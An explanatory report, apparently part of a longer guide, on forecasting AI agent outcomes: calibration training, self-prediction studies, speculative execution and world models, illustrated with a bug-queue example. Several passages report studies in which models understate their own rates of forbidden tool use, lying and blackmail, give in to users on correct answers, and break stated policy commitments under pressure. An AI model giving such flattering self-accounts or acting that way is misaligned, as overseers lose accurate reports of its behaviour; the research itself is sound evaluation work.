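All the forecasts for agent runs so far come from prompting. Hathidara instead used reinforcement learning to train an executor's confidence directly. At every step, the executor writes an action and its probability $c$ that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, its outcome $Y$, 1 for success and 0 for failure, becomes the label for every step, and each step earns the reward

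$$r = 1-(c-Y)^2$$

which is 1 minus the Brier penalty. In an attempt that fails, a step with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.19 and a step with 0.2 earns 0.96. The executor makes six attempts at each task, and training compares each step with the average for the group:

$$A = (Y-\bar{Y}) + (r-\bar{r})$$

The first part reinforces steps from attempts that did better than the other attempts at the same task. The second reinforces steps whose confidence was closer to the outcome than the group's average. The reward also includes small terms for writing the number in the right format and for keeping the forecasts from collapsing to a single value or to 0 and 1.

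The main live experiment compared four versions of the reward, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. AUROC over the first three steps of an attempt rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. A control that trained only the format of the answer barely changed either measure. The confidence training didn't reduce the executor's success rate, which stayed near 20%.

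Most of the improvement in ECE probably came from learning that failure is common. Average confidence fell from 48% before training to between 8% and 16% afterwards, and only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts (failed attempts tend to be longer). The Brier score over the first three steps, which is a better guide, fell from 0.23 to between 0.14 and 0.16. Always predicting the success rate would have scored about 0.16, so the best version did only slightly better than that.

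Training made the executor better at recognising hard tasks, which is what a planner needs before a run. At the first step, before any response from the environment, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But the executor was no better at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. And when Hathidara kept only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, 35% to 36% of attempts at them succeeded, no better than the 36% before training. The untrained model could already rank whole tasks after a few steps, so training mainly made the information available sooner.

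In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the same training did improve the comparison between attempts at the same task during the first three steps, though the control couldn't establish whether the confidence reward was responsible. A larger 14-billion-parameter model improved slightly in ALFWorld, but the gain could be due to chance. These results may not carry over to a coding executor that works for hours.

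### Models released since mid-2026

Better models are still overconfident. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, 26 engineering tasks such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. The executor could work with example cases, but its score came from hidden ones. After each run, the model read the log and forecast its score on the hidden cases, from 0 to 100.

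All fourteen models forecast too high, by 21 points on average. Their forecast ranges were meant to contain the score 80% of the time but did so in 55% of runs, and in another 44% the score was below the range. The models expected to score about 5 points lower on the hidden cases than on the examples, but the real difference was 18 points. In software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every check on the example cases and then scored zero on the hidden ones. The same thing can happen in the bug queue if the executor judges its fix by a test it wrote itself.

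Some of the 21 points may come from how Cole and colleagues chose the tasks. They rejected any on which a leading agent had already done well, so a forecaster that was accurate on ordinary engineering work would look overconfident on the remaining tasks. The forecasts still aren't safe to use on hard tasks, but a team shouldn't subtract 21 points from every forecast about easy ones.

The forecasts were still useful for choosing between attempts. When Cole and colleagues picked the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight, they got 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given. On two tasks, they also gave finished runs another hour. In some of these runs, they told the model to test each change against the example cases and keep the original if nothing was better. The model kept its original work more often in those runs than in the others (18% against 3%), but its scores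 were no higher.

The models' optimism doesn't extend to how long tasks will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how long tasks would take them, and most of the forecasts were too long. A correction fitted to forecasts of success therefore can't be assumed to work for forecasts of time.

### Asking, recalibrating or training

Asking the planner for a probability of success takes almost no effort and requires no past runs. The estimate may help the team order its bug queue, but the team shouldn't compare it with a threshold such as 62% until it has checked the planner's earlier forecasts against actual outcomes.

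Recalibration on past runs does this. Platt scaling, for example, can work on the log-odds of the forecast:

$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = a\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b$$

Here $c'$ is the corrected forecast, and the team estimates $a$ and $b$ from past runs. If the executor has fixed half of the bugs with an 80% forecast, one possible fit is $a=1$ and $b=-1.39$. An 80% forecast then becomes 50%, a 90% forecast becomes 69% and a 30% forecast becomes 10%. With the $62\%$ threshold from the start of this section, the leap-year bug now goes to a person, while a bug with a 90% forecast still goes to the executor.

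Fifty past runs would be enough to reveal a bias of 30 points, since the standard error of a success rate near 50% would be about 7 points, but not to show the shape of the curve in much detail. The runs must come from the same executor on similar work and include some bugs that the planner expected it to fail on. If the fitted $a$ is close to zero, every bug gets nearly the same corrected forecast, which means the planner's original forecasts contain little information about which bugs are hard. In that case, a statistical predictor like the one Ge and colleagues built from task difficulty is a better use of effort than another prompt.

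Training could improve the ranking, which recalibration with a positive $a$ can't do, but it takes far more resources. Hathidara's live training took 2,880 attempts for each version of the reward, and a team needs access to the model's weights and tasks with reliable automatic scoring. Because so much of the improvement in calibration came from learning the base rate, a fair comparison would use an untrained model whose forecasts the team has already recalibrated. For a bug queue that runs on a commercial model, it makes sense to start with recalibration and refit whenever the executor's model, prompt or tools change.

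## Forecasting what the executor will do

A forecast of success doesn't cover what the executor will do along the way. For the leap-year bug, the team may want to know whether the executor will run the whole test suite after its last edit, or change a file that nobody should edit by hand. If the planner and the executor run on the same model, the planner could predict what it would do itself, but this only helps if a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can.

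### Does a model predict itself best?

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues designed the test that later work builds on. They showed a model a prompt and asked it to predict a property of the answer it would give, such as its second character, whether it was an even number, or whether it chose the more wealth-seeking option. They then gave the model the same prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction. If they had asked for the whole answer, the model could have ignored the question and just answered the prompt. The model had to reply immediately, without written reasoning.

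Before training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a guesser who always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. For the main comparison, they trained GPT-4o to predict a less capable model, Llama 3.1 70B, using the same number and mix of examples that Llama had received about itself. Llama's accuracy in predicting itself was still 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. They concluded that Llama had "privileged access" to facts about itself that GPT-4o could not learn from the examples.

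Song and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They argue that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. Every model is most similar to itself, so it should predict itself best even without any special access. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to each model's access to the abstractions it learned in training. But he thinks these experiments don't show that a model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

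For someone choosing a planner, an advantage from similarity is as useful as one from introspection. If similarity is the source, a planner from the same model family would also get part of the benefit. The advantage's reliability matters more, and later evidence is mixed. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although another pair of models showed an own-model advantage on one task. Binder and colleagues themselves found that models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and an agent's run is a very long output.

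A planner also knows less about its executor than the phrase "predicting itself" suggests. The two share weights, but the planner has a different prompt and no access to the executor's reasoning. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its experiments between a model that reflects on a sentence it has just written and a fresh copy that reads the sentence afterwards. The planner is like the fresh copy, except that it has to make its forecast before the executor has written anything.

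### Nine kinds of behaviour

The properties in the *Looking Inward* test are far from what a planner needs to know. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar tested forecasts of how often a model will behave in a given way, across nine evaluations. Seven covered bias between demographic groups, use of forbidden tools under pressure, accuracy on exam questions, giving in to a user who disagrees, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The other two measured how often an airline booking agent made changes against the airline's policy and how often it transferred the customer to a person.

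Each evaluation has a set of conditions. In the evaluation of giving in, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. The forecaster predicts the rate for each subject. Its score is the correlation $r$ between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A forecaster that gives every subject the same number scores 0. Like AUROC, correlation doesn't change if every forecast is 30 points too low.

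The study had twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen prediction methods, which varied the information the forecaster had, whom the question was about, and whether the forecaster gave a rate or chose between two situations. The controls keep the information the same but remove the model from the question, or ignore its answers altogether. These are the most useful comparisons, averaged over models and evaluations:

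| What the forecaster had | Whose behaviour it described | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | Its own | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Its own | +0.19 |
| The same measured rates | The model's, described by an outside model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Its own | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | Capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
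| The exact test items | Other models', each describing itself | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates in the same conditions | No question asked | +0.53 |

A model's predictions of its own behaviour were almost useless when it saw only a description of the situation. They improved when it saw the exact items, but it did just as well when asked about AI agents in general. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.10 to +0.03, so any advantage from asking about the model itself is probably very small. Each model's answers also matched other models' behaviour (+0.25) nearly as well as its own (+0.27).

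The best predictor in the table was the average of the other models' measured rates, which can be computed without querying the model being predicted. This works when models tend to fail on the same subjects. For how often Llama 3.3 70B gives in to disagreement, the average had a correlation of +0.37 with the measured rates across subjects. Llama's own forecasts reached +0.20 after it had seen the items. When it had only a description, it forecast 0% for every subject.

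A model can't show self-knowledge on an evaluation where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of the variation is specific to each model:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and $c$ is the noise ceiling, the best correlation that measurement noise allows. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.9, the share is 0.89. The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models do poorly on the same subjects, and about 0.10 for choosing the answer with more points. It was highest for demographic bias and the two airline evaluations, reaching about 0.97 for policy violations.

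Self-knowledge could have helped most in the policy evaluation, which is the closest to a real executor, because other models' behaviour was no guide there (−0.09). But the models' self-forecasts reached only +0.01 from a description, +0.11 from the opening of the task and +0.15 from their own record. These figures are imprecise because each model had only seven test conditions. The forecaster also saw only the start of an episode that could last 40 steps, so the models may have failed because long interactions are hard to forecast, a problem planners share, rather than because they lacked self-knowledge.

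Self-prediction added some information beyond the other models' average. After accounting for that average, forecasts made from the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20), mostly from two behaviours, demographic bias and giving in to disagreement. Some of that correlation may come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge. The frontier models' accounts of themselves were not detectably better than the smaller models' (a difference of +0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17), though the interval doesn't rule out a modest improvement with scale.

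### A bias towards good behaviour

The only consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and models given the exact items predicted rates 9 points lower. Forecasts of forbidden tool use were the least accurate, averaging 42 points below the measured rate.

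The reason seems to be that "would you" invites a statement of policy. When asked about themselves, models often answered that they would not do it and gave a rate of exactly 0, but they gave graded estimates for a typical AI assistant. In the bug queue, it would be better to ask how often a capable coding agent would skip the full test suite on a bug like this one than to ask the executor whether it would. Answers to the two questions rank conditions differently, so the generic question isn't just a corrected version of the personal one, but its answers were at least as accurate and less biased.

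Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, measured the gap between models' stated commitments and their behaviour. They tested three open-weight models on workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields. In each run, they first asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. The model then chose among several options in a scenario, and a follow-up message challenged its choice. A separate model rated the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice followed the rules.

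All 5,760 runs scored 4 or 5 for commitment. Yet with the standard persona and memory file in the prompt, Gemma still broke the rules after the challenge in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%. These rates are low, but they come from multiple-choice scenarios and may differ in open-ended agent work.

Treated as 100% forecasts of compliance, these commitments have Brier scores between 0.029 and 0.062, slightly worse than always forecasting each model's actual compliance rate (0.028 to 0.058). Nearly every run began with the same strong commitment, so the commitments could hardly help predict which runs would go wrong. Kang and colleagues suggest that asking about the specific scenario might produce more varied answers, but they didn't test this.

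### Training a model on its own record

If models lack this knowledge, training might supply it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. They used the tendency to endorse a behaviour more often when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no", which varies a lot between models. Each training example showed several questions of one kind, and the correct response was how many times out of 100 the model had answered "yes" to such questions.

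The training worked, but it also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. On kinds of question not in the training data, the correlation between Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts and its own behaviour rose from 0.76 to 0.85. Its new forecasts matched its behaviour before training even better, with a correlation of 0.95. Gemma's behaviour changed less, and its forecasts fitted the old and new behaviour about equally well (0.94 and 0.95). Blandfort and Pawar say that the forecasts of Llama, whose behaviour changed most, also partly describe its old behaviour. Their figures suggest the opposite, with a correlation of 0.93 for the new behaviour and 0.74 for the old.

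A team that trains an executor this way therefore has to measure its behaviour again afterwards, and may need to repeat the training until forecasts and behaviour agree. Forecasts can also improve without any gain in self-knowledge, because training can make a model behave more like other models, which makes it easier to predict. After one round of training, Gemma's forecasts about its demographic bias improved by 0.41, but a forecast based on other models' behaviour also improved by 0.12, so at most 0.29 of the gain can count as self-knowledge.

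The gains were also narrow. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the *Looking Inward* training and got similar results, with Llama's accuracy at predicting its answers to single prompts rising from 45.8% to 73.6%. But its forecasts of how often it does things barely improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesize that a model already computes its answer to a single prompt when it reads that prompt, so training only has to teach it to report the result, whereas no single pass computes a rate across many situations. If that's right, an executor could learn to predict its next action from the current state much more easily than how often it skips tests.

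### Guessing the next action

Engineers already collect large numbers of next-action forecasts to make agents faster. An agent spends much of its time waiting for its model to reason or for a tool to respond. In speculative execution, a predictor guesses the next action during that wait, and the system starts that action early. Code then compares the guess with the action the executor chooses. If they match, the result is ready sooner. Otherwise, the system discards the guess and runs the chosen action.

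A discarded guess must leave no lasting effects. *BunshinRL* (2026) runs the guessed tool call in a copy of the workspace and deletes the changes if the guess doesn't match the actual call. *TomasuLLM* (2026) hides a guess's effects until the main agent issues the same action. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or placing an order, are unsuitable for guessing ahead.

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in several settings. In chess, at least one of three guesses matched the next move 54.7% of the time, which cut playing time by 19.5%. In a simulated online shop, 22% to 38% of guessed tool calls were right, depending on the predictor. This was harder because the predictor also had to guess what the customer would say next. In question answering with Wikipedia searches, three guesses included the right call up to 46% of the time.

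This is an unusually clean test because each guess comes before the action and is hidden from the executor, so it can't influence what the executor does. A program checks the guess, usually within seconds. In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) also recorded the executor's runs once and replayed them, so every predictor was tested on exactly the same actions.

The test is sound only if the guess stays hidden from the executor. Ye and colleagues also built a system for tuning an operating system in which guesses took effect immediately and the slower model read a history of them before deciding, so they could influence its decision. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEAP* that even when the guesses are hidden, running both models at once can slightly change the executor's outputs.

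Hit rates are also strict. A predicted tool call usually counts only if its name and all its arguments match, so a predicted search for "leap year bug" is a miss if the executor searches for "leap-year bug". A hit rate scores only the top guess or guesses, so it can't show whether the predictor's probabilities are calibrated.

### The same model or a record of its actions

The LEAP experiments come closest to the choice a planner's designer faces. The executor was Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues trained one predictor, with only 0.6 billion parameters, on the executor's past actions. Another predictor was the executor itself with reasoning turned off. The table shows how often each predicted the exact next action on four benchmarks. The last column shows how often the executor chose the same action when it reasoned through the same situation again.

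| Benchmark | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained on the record | Executor, no reasoning | Executor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI (planning) | 13% | 75% | 77% | 97% |
| TaskBench (planning) | 25% | 75% | 85% | 97% |
| τ²-bench (telephone support) | 8% | 64% | 43% | 65% |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 2% | 67% | 63% | 92% |

On τ²-bench, the small model with a record of the executor's actions predicted what the executor would do much better than the executor's quick answer did. It was also about as good as running the executor again, so there was little room for improvement. On TaskBench the executor's quick answer was better, and on the other two benchmarks the differences were within the margin of error. Using the same model to predict itself therefore helps in some cases, but turning off its reasoning can change its decision enough to remove the advantage.

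The small model predicted poorly on benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. After training on TaskBench, it predicted 23% of actions on OpenAGI, and after training on OpenAGI, it predicted 30% on TaskBench. Within OpenAGI, it got 82% right on tasks whose sequence of actions also appeared in training, but 65% on the rest. Predictions were also better when the model trained on what the executor had actually done. When Xu and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's correct answers instead, agreement with the executor fell from 67% to 51% on BFCL. A planner makes the same mistake if it forecasts the correct action when the executor tends to take a different one.

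In other experiments, the executor predicted itself better than other models did, but the results don't show whether this was because it was the same model or because it was more capable. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate While You Reason*, found that a 4-billion-parameter agent predicted its own next tool call 29% of the time, compared with 19% for the best smaller model from its family. They didn't test a different model of the same size or larger. Training the agent to predict its next call raised its hit rate to 61% without reducing its success on the kinds of task it had trained on. On other kinds of task, the hit rate still rose, but training the forecast again changed the executor, and its success fell, for example from 36% to 30% on shop support.

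Predictions of an executor's exact actions get much better as the predictor sees more of its reasoning. In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B predict its next tool just as it began to reason, and it was right 75% to 99.6% of the time across five benchmarks. On GAIA, a set of research questions, it named the right tool 98% of the time but got the exact arguments right only 8% of the time. Argument accuracy rose to 61% after four fifths of the reasoning and 98% at the end, when there was little left to predict. A planner makes its forecast before any of this reasoning exists, so it can reasonably predict that the executor will start with a search, but probably not the exact query.

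Records of past runs can also improve predictions without any training. Li, Ye and colleagues gave their predictor, GPT-4.1-mini, a table of which actions tend to follow which, similar episodes from past runs, and a list of its own repeated mistakes. The best combination raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 19.8% to 23.7% on a web-browsing benchmark and from 12.7% to 19.9% on a customer-service benchmark. These gains are modest, but the method needed no access to model weights, and ordinary use already produces the records.

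### Choosing where the forecast comes from

For the bug queue, the best starting point is to count what the executor did in past runs. If it ran the whole test suite after its last edit in 45 of its last 50 runs, the forecast is 90%, with a standard error of about 4 points. The team can then split the count by something the planner knows beforehand, such as whether the suite takes more than ten minutes, as long as each group still has enough runs. The runs should be on real bugs, because when Blandfort and Pawar measured models on invented scenarios similar to the real ones, the results had a correlation of only 0.14 with actual behaviour.

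If the executor is new, the team could use other models' runs on the same kinds of bug, which were the best predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's comparison. This works for behaviour that most models share, such as struggling with the same difficult code, but it may fail for habits that differ between models, such as how strictly they follow a policy. Kang and colleagues' persona and memory file raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but made no clear difference to the other two models. So after changing the executor's model, the team should treat the old counts as provisional until it has new runs.

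A model is more useful when the bug is unusual and the counts don't cover it. The planner should get the bug report, the plan and the executor's record on similar bugs, and estimate what a capable coding agent would do. It doesn't need to run on the same model as the executor, because an outside model made better use of a model's record than the model itself did (+0.28 against +0.19).

Asking the executor makes most sense for predicting its next action in a specific situation. The most direct way to ask is to run it, with its usual prompt and reasoning, in a disposable copy of the repository. This takes as much compute as the real step, and one rerun shows only one action the executor might take. On τ²-bench, even a full rerun matched only 65% of the time. The team should do this in a separate conversation, because an answer left in the executor's context could affect what it does later.

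The team can log forecasts from several of these sources for the same event. After a few dozen new bugs, it can compare the sources' Brier scores and drop any source that does no better than the simple count.

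## Forecasting what an action will lead to

A planner can predict the executor's actions perfectly and still be wrong about $E$, the environment's response. For example, it may not predict that a missing library will stop the test suite from starting. A world model estimates this response before the executor acts.

The method is older than language-model agents. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) recounts how reinforcement learning researchers, including Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018, trained models on past transitions to predict future states and rewards. Some early web agents used the same idea. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a design by Chae and colleagues in which a world model predicted the page that each candidate action would lead to. Another model scored the predicted pages, and the agent took the action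 with the best score. This worked better than scoring the actions alone.

### One turn of the loop

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a full version of this loop in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*. The agent first proposes up to eight next actions. Suppose the executor in the bug queue has opened the date-parsing file and read the comment saying that a script generates it. The agent proposes three actions: edit the file anyway, edit the script and regenerate the file, or search for other code that parses dates.

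The world model then predicts, in text, what the environment would return after each action. For the direct edit, it might predict that the crash test passes but the next build overwrites the fix. An evaluator, also a language model, reads each prediction and gives the action a cost from 0 to 100, based on progress towards the goal and risk. Say the costs are 40 for the direct edit, 10 for editing the script and 30 for the search. The agent turns each cost $C_k$ into a weight:

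$$w_k = \frac{e^{-C_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-C_j/\lambda}}$$

Raising the setting $\lambda$ makes the weights favour low costs less strongly. At Lu and colleagues' default of 10, editing the script gets a weight of 84%, the search 11% and the direct edit 4%. At 50, the weights are 45%, 30% and 25%. A final controller reads the candidates, predictions and weights, then picks a candidate or writes a new action. In one set of experiments, it chose a candidate with the highest weight 78% to 84% of the time.

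The environment carries out only that action. The agent adds the real observation to its history and starts the loop again, so it never commits to a long simulated plan.

Lu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best possible one, when both are judged by their true costs:

$$\text{extra cost} \le \delta_{\text{sel}} + \Delta_{\text{cov}} + 2\epsilon + \lambda \ln N$$

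Here $\Delta_{\text{cov}}$ is the gap between the best candidate and the best possible action, $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the predicted costs, and $N$ is the number of candidates. $\delta_{\text{sel}}$ is how much worse the controller's choice is than a random draw using the weights. With eight candidates and $\lambda=10$, the last term alone is about 21 points out of 100, so the limit is too loose to guarantee a good decision. It does show that accurate predictions can't help if the right action isn't among the candidates or the controller ignores the weights.

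The agent should also compare its prediction with what happened. An exact text match is too strict, because a real terminal prints timestamps and process numbers that no model could predict. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the world model that predicted the memory error in an earlier example, uses a scoring rule that requires file contents and calculated results to match exactly, while timestamps and process numbers only need the right format and a plausible value.

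Without this comparison, an agent may continue with a plan that has already failed. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) studied a text game about searching rooms for a coin. With the more aggressive planning methods, in 809 of 3,953 planning rounds, a move led to a different room from the one in the plan. The game used only the direction of each move, so the plan continued from the wrong room. In 805 of those rounds, the game rejected a later action in the same plan.

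### How errors grow with distance

If a world model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all twenty steps of a task right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Real errors often aren't independent. If the model predicted every step correctly on 95% of tasks and every step incorrectly on the rest, its chance of getting all twenty right would still be 95%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, therefore treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. The evidence it reviews suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly.

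Errors can also cause further errors. To look several steps ahead, a world model has to use its own predictions as input. If it wrongly predicts that a library is present, it will go on to predict test results for a suite that could never start. For states described by numbers, suppose each step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$. After $H$ steps, the error can reach

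$$\epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

which is about 57 times the one-step error when $L=1.1$ and $H=20$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same kind of growth. Text has no such natural measure of distance, but *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) found a similar effect by inserting a false fact into a simulation. When the model fed each prediction into the next, it kept carrying the false fact forward.

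How quickly accuracy falls depends on the environment. *From Word to World* (2025) trained world models on three structured text environments and reported consistency of 91% to 96%, meaning that action sequences generated in simulation mostly worked in the real environment. Predictions drifted more in open-ended environments, but real observations reduced the drift. For predicted images of app screens, *Imagine to Act* (2026) found that quality fell from 71 after one step to 49 after ten.

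In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much real feedback helps. They asked eight language models to predict changes in simulated worlds and compared the predictions with the exact results from a program. A prediction counted as correct only if it named both the right property and its new value. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, falls when a model predicts changes that don't happen or misses ones that do.

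| What the model had | Score at the start | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules, no feedback | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Brief descriptions, no feedback | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Brief descriptions, real changes reported after each action | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Feedback kept the score almost level. But when Chen and colleagues asked models to predict 48 time units ahead in one go, the average score was only about 0.15, and no model scored above 0.23. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the models with feedback also controlled a character in the world. With brief descriptions and no feedback, models were much better at predicting which rules would take effect (0.28 to 0.50) than the resulting values (0.03 to 0.15). In the bug queue, this would be like knowing that a change will break some tests but not which ones.

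These results favour short simulations that restart from real observations. A planner that needs to forecast the whole run can still use past success rates, as described earlier, instead of multiplying probabilities across twenty simulated steps.

Considering more candidate actions can make the planner more likely to choose one that the world model wrongly predicts will succeed. Suppose none of eight possible actions would work, and the world model independently has a 5% chance of wrongly predicting success for each one. The chance that at least one looks successful is $1-0.95^8$, or about 34%, and the planner will probably choose it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation, because searching more actions finds more of the model's mistakes. A world model's average accuracy can therefore overstate its accuracy on the actions the planner chooses. As with bugs that never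 reach the executor, the team can check this only by trying a random sample of the rejected actions, here in a disposable copy of the repository.

### Simulating the wrong executor

Even a perfect world model can only predict the results of the actions it is given. If the planner simulates the steps it would take itself, the simulation provides little information about what will happen when an executor would take different steps.

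Suppose the planner simulates its own way of fixing the leap-year bug and correctly finds that it works 90% of the time. The executor takes that route in only 40% of its runs, and its other routes work half the time, so the executor's real chance of success is $0.4\times0.9 + 0.6\times0.5$, or 66%. The planner's forecast is 24 points too high, even though the world model was accurate.

A better method is to let the actual executor, with its usual prompt and tools, choose each action while the world model predicts the response to each one. Repeating this gives a sample of the action sequences the executor might produce. The world model must predict accurately for the actions this executor tends to take, including its mistakes. *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s benchmark uses actions by strong agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.6 in the text environments, so a good score may not carry over to an executor that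 makes more unusual errors.

*Plans Are Not Executions* (2026) found the same problem in systems where a separate controller carries out a planned movement. The world model scores the planned path, but the controller may follow a different one. Giving the world model the actual path instead didn't necessarily improve the ranking of plans, because the model still processed it as a plan, with built-in assumptions about how a controller would carry it out. A team that changes a world model's inputs therefore needs to check the forecasts again.

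Using the same model as planner and executor doesn't remove the mismatch between them, because the two copies may describe the starting state differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had both roles describe the same screen in two grid-based games (*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*). Two copies of Claude Opus 5 gave conflicting descriptions at 26.5% of handoffs, and two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did so at 41.6%. With text instead of images, the figures fell to 9.6% and 2.5%, respectively. A text-based bug queue may therefore have fewer conflicts, although its planner and executor often receive different information.

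Li and colleagues found at least one conflict in 85% of the failed runs they analysed. This is weak evidence that conflicts cause failure, because a run with many handoffs will probably contain one even if it succeeds. Their experiments are more convincing. When they gave a GPT-5.6 Sol planner and a GPT-5.6 Terra executor correct descriptions of the state, conflicts fell from 61.9% to 7.3% of handoffs, and success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. Correct descriptions also help each role make better decisions on its own, so agreement may not explain the whole gain. For the bug queue, a simple precaution is to have the harness give both roles the same list of files, installed libraries and test results before any simulation.

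### When an exact simulator doesn't help

An accurate forecast is useful only if the agent asks for it at the right time and acts on it sensibly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* by giving agents a simulator in which they could try actions without affecting the real environment. The simulator was an exact copy of the current environment, so its forecasts contained no errors. The agents were nine vision-language models, which can read images as well as text, and their tasks were crossing a frozen lake, navigating a room, moving objects with a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles.

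Each model ran in three modes: without being told about the simulator, with the option to use it at any time, and with instructions to simulate actions before taking them. The table shows average success rates and the share of runs in which each model used the simulator when it was optional.

| Model | Used it when optional | Success without it | Success when optional | Success when required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
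| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Optional access to the simulator lowered success for six models and raised it by only one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Requiring models to use the simulator lowered success for all nine.

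Qian and colleagues also gave the models questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Five of the nine models used it on fewer than 1% of questions, and GPT-5 never used it. The researchers estimate that agents misused simulated results about 15% of the time.

Qian and colleagues trace the failures to how models decide what to simulate, interpret the result and act on it. In the agentic tasks, models often kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Models also tended to test only their first idea. An executor that simulates only the direct edit to the parser may find that the crash test passes but miss the script that will overwrite the edit. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several different ideas and choosing between them, as Lu and colleagues' loop does.

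Some of the fall in success may simply be due to having too few turns left for real actions. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, each simulation uses one of the run's 15 turns, and GPT-4o-mini made about 12 simulation calls per run when simulation was required. A fairer test would limit simulations and real actions separately.

The effects on individual runs are also hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the optional simulator in only 0.3% of navigation runs, but 31% of all navigation runs had a different outcome from the matching run without the simulator. Nearly all of those changes must come from the longer instructions or from ordinary variation between runs. The experiment shows that accurate forecasts alone don't guarantee better decisions, though the models are old by late-2026 standards and newer ones may use a simulator better.

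### Better predictions and better agents

*Qwen-AgentWorld* measured prediction and agent performance separately. For prediction, a judge model compared 2,170 simulated responses with real ones and scored them on accuracy, consistency and three other qualities. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 out of 100, up from 54.7 for its base model and barely ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The model's scores ranged from 38 for web searches to 68 for both software engineering and tool calls, so its average is a poor guide to how well it predicts a particular executor's environment.

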